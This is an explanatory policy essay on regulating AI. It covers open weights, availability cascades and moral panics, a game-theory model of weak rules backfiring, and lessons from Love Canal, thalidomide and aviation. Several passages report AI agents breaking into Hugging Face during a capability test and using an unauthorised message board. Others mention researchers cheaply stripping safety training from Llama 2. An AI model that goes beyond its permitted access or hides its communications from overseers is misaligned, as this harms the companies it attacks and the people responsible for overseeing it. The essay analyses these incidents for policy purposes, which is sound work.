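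This reply works less well for a licence. Officials can refuse or delay a licence, and established companies know the officials and have more to spend on lawyers. Regulatory capture would make this worse. A high revenue threshold may not help if a small company has to apply as soon as it trains a capable model. Even a duty that exempts small companies can affect them indirectly. A law that required large developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model could in effect stop them from publishing weights, which many smaller companies build their products on.

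### Open models as a check on power

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to share power over AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* opposes open release for the most capable systems but lists substantial benefits of openness. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and examine it without the developer's permission. They also depend less on a handful of providers, because a company can't raise the price of a copy they already have or switch it off on a government's orders.

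Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take a copy away from a criminal, watch how the copy is used or correct a fault in it. Safety training offers little protection either. Researchers removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the cost may differ for current models, but anybody who has the weights can still retrain them. Regulators can therefore learn little about the altered versions from a safety test of the original model.

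How much power open release spreads depends partly on how far open models are behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face attack. If so, open models would be strong enough both to weaken a monopoly and to cause serious harm. A delay of the same length matters more if AI progress speeds up. In the growth example above, group B starts with half as much as group A because it is eight years behind. Once a doubling takes only a year, a group has half as much if it is just one year behind. Even a short delay could then leave open models too weak to counter a group with exclusive access to the frontier.

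Open weights also don't provide the computers needed to run a model at scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, and a small company with an equally good model could run only a fraction of that number. Open release doesn't necessarily create many independent developers either. Public repositories hold millions of models, but *MAIAM* notes that a large share are variations on a small number of originals. If the companies behind those originals stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but might get no new ones. Open release therefore does more to widen access to AI than to spread control over its future development.

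*MAIAM* proposes three levels of access as a compromise. Anyone could download limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, under conditions that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and their access would be controlled and recorded. Public bodies, not developers, would decide which level applies, so a company couldn't use safety as an excuse to exclude its competitors.

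That arrangement moves power from companies to the bodies that do the vetting. In the US, the obvious candidate for this role is the federal testing centre, whose staff already report informally to the White House. An administration could give access to its allies and refuse it to a hostile newspaper, a state government or the opposition. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would make this harder. The law could also guarantee access for Congress, the courts and independent researchers. They could then check what the executive and the companies do with the same systems, without anyone having to publish the weights.

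## How fear can send policy wrong

Governments often write safety rules soon after a frightening event, when voters are paying attention and opponents find it awkward to object. These rules can work well, but they can also miss the danger that caused the alarm, and research on earlier scares helps explain why.

### How a fear spreads

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It is reasonable for anyone without statistics, but it makes a danger on last night's news seem more likely than one nobody has mentioned for years.

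Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind can feed on itself, a process they call an availability cascade. A striking event gets people talking about a risk, the talk brings more examples to mind, and the risk then seems more plausible, which leads to more talk.

Some people join in because they know little about the risk and reasonably assume that their worried neighbours know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Both make the belief look better supported than it is. Campaigners, companies and politicians who understand this can try to start a cascade, for selfish or generous reasons. For example, companies that want to limit lawsuits publicise strikingly large damages awards.

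Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with earth and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built. After the canal overflowed in 1976, tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that these levels were not threatening, but frightening newspaper stories had already spread. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours and took the story to national television.

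The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978. The governor, who was in a close re-election race, agreed to pay for 239 families to move. In 1980, a study reporting chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents leaked to the press before other scientists had reviewed it, and reviewers later discredited it. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress then passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among residents.

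The account draws heavily on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who doubted many environmental scares, so it probably gives the residents too little credit. A company had buried chemicals where a school later stood, and the EPA had begun drafting a law on waste dumps before the publicity. The scare seems to have mainly affected when Congress acted and how much it spent on a problem that already existed.

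American politics in the summer and autumn of 2026 partly fits this pattern. Within weeks of the striking Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress were promoting bills that referred to rogue agents and kill switches. But polls had found widespread unease about AI before July, so the break-in did not create it. Outside investigators also confirmed what the agents had done, whereas the chromosome study was discredited under review. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. It can also spread reassurance, if people worried about AI keep quiet because everyone around them treats the danger as a joke.

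Kuran and Sunstein want to protect civil servants from sudden public pressure, have other scientists review the evidence agencies use, and compare the costs and benefits of new rules. They also propose a public website with reliable information about risks, which would be the easiest of these ideas to copy for AI. People now have little to consult, since the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research and California's yearly summary of AI incidents will be anonymous.

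Shielding officials from the public is more controversial. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises Sunstein's later work, which would respond to irrational public fear by giving authority to experts insulated from politics. With AI, officials who stopped listening to voters could listen mainly to the industry, which employs most of the experts. Voters may also care about what an expert's estimate of deaths leaves out, such as who decides how much risk everyone else must accept.

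### Vivid outcomes and forgotten odds

People can also demand action against a disaster they know is unlikely. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. After a plane crash, some people refuse to fly while admitting that the danger is tiny.

His test is whether people respond when the odds change. Someone might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The average loss is only 90 cents, but a very cautious person could still want the protection. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of that loss, which averages less than a cent, the odds would hardly be affecting the decision. Something similar happens with frightening risks. In one experiment, the amount people would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk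 from drinking water did not change when the risk varied tenfold.

This neglect can also make people ignore real dangers. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade, although the risk has not fallen. A legislature that follows public feeling may therefore do too much just after an incident and too little a few years later.

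It is harder to accuse people of neglecting the odds of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what the odds are. Estimates such as Geoffrey Hinton's are personal judgements, and others think the chance is close to zero. Sunstein himself grants that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case.

The criticism that people ignore probability applies better to events that can be counted. A senator who cites METR's 44 incidents as proof that agents are out of control, without asking how many agents ran normally, makes this mistake. An executive who dismisses the incidents because most agents behave well makes it too, since a company that runs millions of tasks a week can have many serious failures even at a very low failure rate.

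People who focus on one bad outcome can also overlook the dangers of preventing it. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that no policy can be cautious about everything, because every precaution creates its own hazards. For example, the Hugging Face attack began in a test meant to measure how dangerous OpenAI's models were. Legislators who consider only the risks of having no rule will miss dangers like that.

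### Moral panics, comic books and lifts

Sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term "moral panic" for a period of intense public fear about a threat to society's values. The media exaggerate the threat, people blame it on a group or product that becomes a "folk devil", and the public demands stricter control. Unlike an availability cascade, which can concern any risk, a moral panic requires a villain and a sense that the villain is corrupting people.

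In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies Cohen's idea to technology, including AI. He finds that people repeatedly marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comic books caused juvenile delinquency. After Senate hearings, publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government regulation, and for decades it restricted what American comics could show.

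Lifts frightened people too, with better reason, because early ones often failed. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope to show that his new brake would stop the fall. A New York department store installed the first passenger lift three years later, but customers refused to use it and the store took it out. In accident cases, judges mostly applied ordinary negligence law, which required reasonable care. Legislatures then added special rules, some of them strange. New York barred women from operating lifts before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

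Dickinson concludes that the general law of negligence, fraud and contract can handle most problems with AI, and that legislators should rarely write rules for a particular technology. In his example, ChatGPT falsely said that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law already provides a way to analyse such a case, even though a machine wrote the words.

That argument is persuasive when a victim can identify the harm and the company can pay for it, but much weaker when a disaster costs more than the company owns. The history is also mixed. Early lift laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, which deal with ways that lifts actually kill people. Dickinson's examples are mostly fears that now seem exaggerated, and a list that included asbestos and leaded petrol would make early regulation look wiser.

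Another reason comic books are a poor comparison for AI agents is that Wertham's critics could deny that comics had harmed anyone, while nobody denies that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The term "moral panic" fits better with worries about what chatbots do to people's character or concentration. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion", and some complaints about AI sound much the same. The resemblance is a good reason to ask for evidence before passing a law, though it doesn't show that the new complaints are wrong.

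### How alarm turns into a poor rule

A frightened legislature may choose a target because it is visible. Data centres are huge, noisy and easy to find, but people outside a company can't see what its AI agents are permitted to do. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Companies could keep using the existing ones, and if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, the same machines could do nearly eight times as much after two years. The moratorium would slow developers down, but it would not stop an agent from breaking into another company.

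Whether a local ban on data centres is a mistake depends on what its supporters want. Voters considered ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. A voter who wanted less noise or lower electricity bills could reasonably support a local ban, and it might give her what she wanted. Her vote would send policy wrong only if politicians treated it as an answer to the danger of losing control of AI.

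Legislators can also respond to an incident with a law that doesn't cover it. Neither a power to block releases nor the AI Kill Switch Act would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. Drafters could catch this error by checking, before a vote, whether a bill would have covered the incident that prompted it.

Some rules have a sound aim but are impossible to follow. Suppose a law required a person to review everything a frontier developer's agents did. Anthropic's agents appear to produce at least 50 million transcripts a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 4.2 million hours, or the full-time work of more than 100,000 people. The company would have to stop using most of its agents or hire people to approve transcripts they had not read. Approving unread transcripts would be worse than having no rule if the public believed somebody was checking them.

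A rule that some companies can follow can be impossible for others. Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Dickinson reports that two small networks could not easily adapt: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. A similar rule for AI could drive small developers out of the market while barely affecting the largest ones, which worry people most.

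A government can also make a gesture instead of a rule. Politicians get credit for reacting immediately, but finding out whether a policy worked takes years, and few voters check. The AI task force's October warning, which told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, was close to a gesture. Developers already inclined to report would do so, but the warning gave those who wanted to hide something little new to fear.

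The White House Accord is harder to judge. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the comic-book code was voluntary too, and many publishers followed it because they expected the government to step in otherwise. The Accord could work the same way if companies believe that Congress or a regulator will act when they break their promises. Its first deadline, 31 December 2026, will be an early test. If a company misses it without consequences, the others will learn that they can ignore the Accord too.

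### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show that a rule that is too weak can make things worse than having no rule.

Their game involves a regulator and two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and an app company adapts it for a particular use, as the vendor of a coding assistant might. They move in this order:

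1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the app company or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build into the model and pays for it.
4. The app company decides how much safety to add and pays for that.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, if the companies divide the revenue equally, their profits are:

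developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety built in)²

app company's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added)²

Without a rule, each company provides 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.50, and each company earns ½ × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the app company, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The product's final safety is already 0.50, but the rule causes it to fall to 0.49. The developer now knows that the app company must reach 0.49 even if the model arrives with no safety built in. If the developer provides none, the app company earns ½ × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049 by complying, which is slightly better than walking away. The developer earns ½ × 0.49 = 0.245 at no cost, which is more than before, so it stops investing.

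The loss is small in this example only because the required level is close to what the companies would have done anyway. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety all the way to 0.38, because the developer would still earn slightly more by providing nothing. Below 0.375, the developer would earn more by investing as before, so the rule would have no effect.

The table follows from the same formulas and keeps the equal division of revenue throughout.

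| Rule | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | App company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| App company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| App company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| App company must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and app company 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

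The last rule doubles safety and leaves both companies richer than with no rule. An informal promise could not achieve this. If the developer built in a safety level of 0.5, the app company would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.250 by going on to 1.0 as promised. It would therefore stop at 0.75, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it does not make the larger investment unless a legal requirement on both companies lets each rely on the other.

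A strict rule on the app company alone also raises safety to 1.0, but the developer then does just enough to keep the app company from leaving and takes all the profit. In practice, many small app companies might give up.

Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring effect extends beyond this example. Whenever costs rise with the square of safety and both companies get some of the revenue, some weak requirement on the app company lowers safety. In their version of the example, the companies bargain over how to split the revenue after they hear the rule. With a requirement of 0.49, the developer's share rises to about 88 percent and the app company makes no profit, but final safety is still 0.49. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again.

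The game shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure perfectly, and it assumes that customers pay for safety. Customers may pay for a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for one that won't attack a stranger. The developer in the game also has no competitors and no reputation to protect, though either might keep a developer from abandoning its safety work.

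The game also assumes that the app company can make up for anything the developer leaves out, which may make rules on app companies look better than they are. A real vendor can restrict an assistant's permissions, but it probably can't remove a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. Laws that put all the duties on businesses that use AI are therefore risky, even if legislators choose them because they seem moderate. In the example, requiring the developer to provide just 0.25, which it was already providing, would prevent the decline.

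The result also helps explain how a company can sincerely want regulation. It may want to spend more on safety but be unable to trust its business partners to do the same. Some developers may instead want rules to keep out competitors, as the head of the FTC suspects.

### What earlier disasters produced

Some of the best safety laws came out of disasters. Thalidomide, a drug that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The scandal led to the American amendments that required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). Congress passed them in 1962, but Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, so legislators had much of the groundwork ready when the public became alarmed. Because trials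 take time, the law also makes some patients wait longer for drugs that work.

Flying has become far safer. In 1959, anyone who boarded a flight in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a fatal crash. Eguiluz and colleagues put the recent figure for the US or EU at 1 in 29 million, more than 1,100 times lower. Congress had created a single federal aviation agency in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Regulators later added systematic safety assessments for aircraft. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with much of the improvement, but jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts also helped, and the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

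In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The accident led to better operator training and control rooms, but American regulators did not approve the construction of another new reactor until 2012. Fear was only part of the reason, since rising costs and slower growth in demand had already led power companies to cancel orders before the accident. Still, coal supplied some of the electricity that new reactors could have provided, and coal smoke kills people every year, though not in a single memorable disaster.

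These laws differ in how closely the remedy matched the cause. Thalidomide harmed babies because nobody had tested it properly for use in pregnancy, and a law that required better testing addressed that failure. After Three Mile Island, better training addressed operators' mistakes, but a long halt in construction did not make existing reactors safer. After Love Canal, Congress committed billions of dollars before scientists had established how much harm the waste had done.

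Aviation regulators also had a better chance of seeing whether their rules worked. Investigators look for the cause of each crash, and officials can compare the number of deaths with the number of flights. Superfund had no such simple measure, and Congress kept paying for it partly because voters continued to rank waste sites among the worst environmental problems.

AI is closer to Love Canal in this respect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that drug regulators usually know what they are looking for. Doctors can recognise liver damage from a new drug, record it and count the cases, because medicine spent more than a century developing the tests and reporting systems. Nobody can do the same for a loss of control that has never happened. For ordinary incidents, however, governments could copy aviation now. They could require developers to report each break-in,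 have outsiders investigate the cause, and publish the number of incidents alongside the number of tasks agents completed.

### Acting before there is proof

Some people who are afraid have understood the danger correctly, so the problems described so far do not necessarily favour waiting until the alarm passes and the evidence is clear. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns which start cascades often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have ignored for too long. For example, the residents of a town may need to complain loudly before officials test the water.

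Waiting also does harm. If a rule would prevent one serious break-in a month, and legislators spend 18 months looking for better evidence, 18 companies suffer a break-in that the rule would have stopped. Nobody will blame a particular senator for those break-ins, but people can easily blame her for a rule that delays a popular product. Politicians therefore have a reason to prefer inaction, regardless of which choice does more harm.

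Supporters of early action add that a technology becomes harder to change as people depend on it more. The philosopher David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma, which Eguiluz and colleagues apply to AI. A government could change a technology cheaply early on, when it doesn't know what will go wrong, but by the time the problems are obvious, change is expensive and slow. A hospital can easily refuse to buy an AI system that keeps no records of its actions, but it would struggle to remove one that already schedules every operation.

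Demanding proof before regulating can also be circular. The companies that build frontier models hold the best evidence about them, and the public learns little of it unless the companies choose to publish it or a law makes them. A legislator who won't support a disclosure law until someone proves it is necessary may be asking for evidence that only the law would reveal. For example, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, and the public had no way of knowing for weeks.

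Legislators may also have only one chance to act, because if they wait for a calm moment, interest may be gone. The earthquake insurance figures suggest that people's willingness to pay for protection peaks soon after a disaster and then declines. Congress passed Superfund and the drug amendments while the public was still alarmed. In 2026, the Senate talks on AI safety stalled about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein sees a use for fear, because people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of real cases in which things went wrong.

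Dickinson makes a serious case for waiting. He argues that legislators can't collect the detailed, constantly changing knowledge they need to regulate a new technology well, so they write rules into law before anyone understands the problems. Early rules can also favour existing designs and the companies that already use them. He would let courts develop the law case by case, after they have seen what happens. Collingridge's dilemma gives this view some support, since it starts from the fact that early regulators don't know what will go wrong.

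The great weakness of case-by-case learning is that courts can learn only from harm that has already occurred. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a way to study disasters before they happen. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The groups repeat the exercise as they learn more. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

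Suppose AI agents cause 20 break-ins a year at an average cost of $5 million, or $100 million in total. Suppose underwriters also see a 1 percent chance each year that an agent disables a hospital network, at a cost of $30 billion. That risk adds 0.01 × $30 billion = $300 million to the expected yearly loss, bringing it to $400 million. An analyst who counted only past events would report a quarter of that. Estimating the likelihood and cost of events that haven't happened can also calm people down, because a frightening story often becomes less convincing when its author has to explain each step and someone else has to price the risk.

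The underwriters' numbers would still be guesses, and a precise-looking guess can mislead people more than admitting ignorance would. No group can price a disaster that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues present a theory and a mathematical model but have not yet shown that the method works for AI. Even so, a published estimate that people can criticise is better than a politician's private impression.

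The dispute becomes easier to resolve if legislators stop asking for the same amount of proof for every rule. Modest evidence of danger is enough to justify requiring developers to keep logs or report break-ins. Such a rule costs a large developer relatively little and produces the evidence that both sides say they want, and Congress can repeal it if it turns out to be useless. A permanent ban does far more harm if it is a mistake, so its supporters should have to show stronger evidence. The hardest decisions concern expensive rules against irreversible disasters, because the evidence that would settle the argument might not appear until the disaster happens.

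Evidence about AI also goes out of date. In an exercise published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but a legislator who cited it in December 2026 as a reason to wait would be relying on a test of models that developers have since replaced several times.
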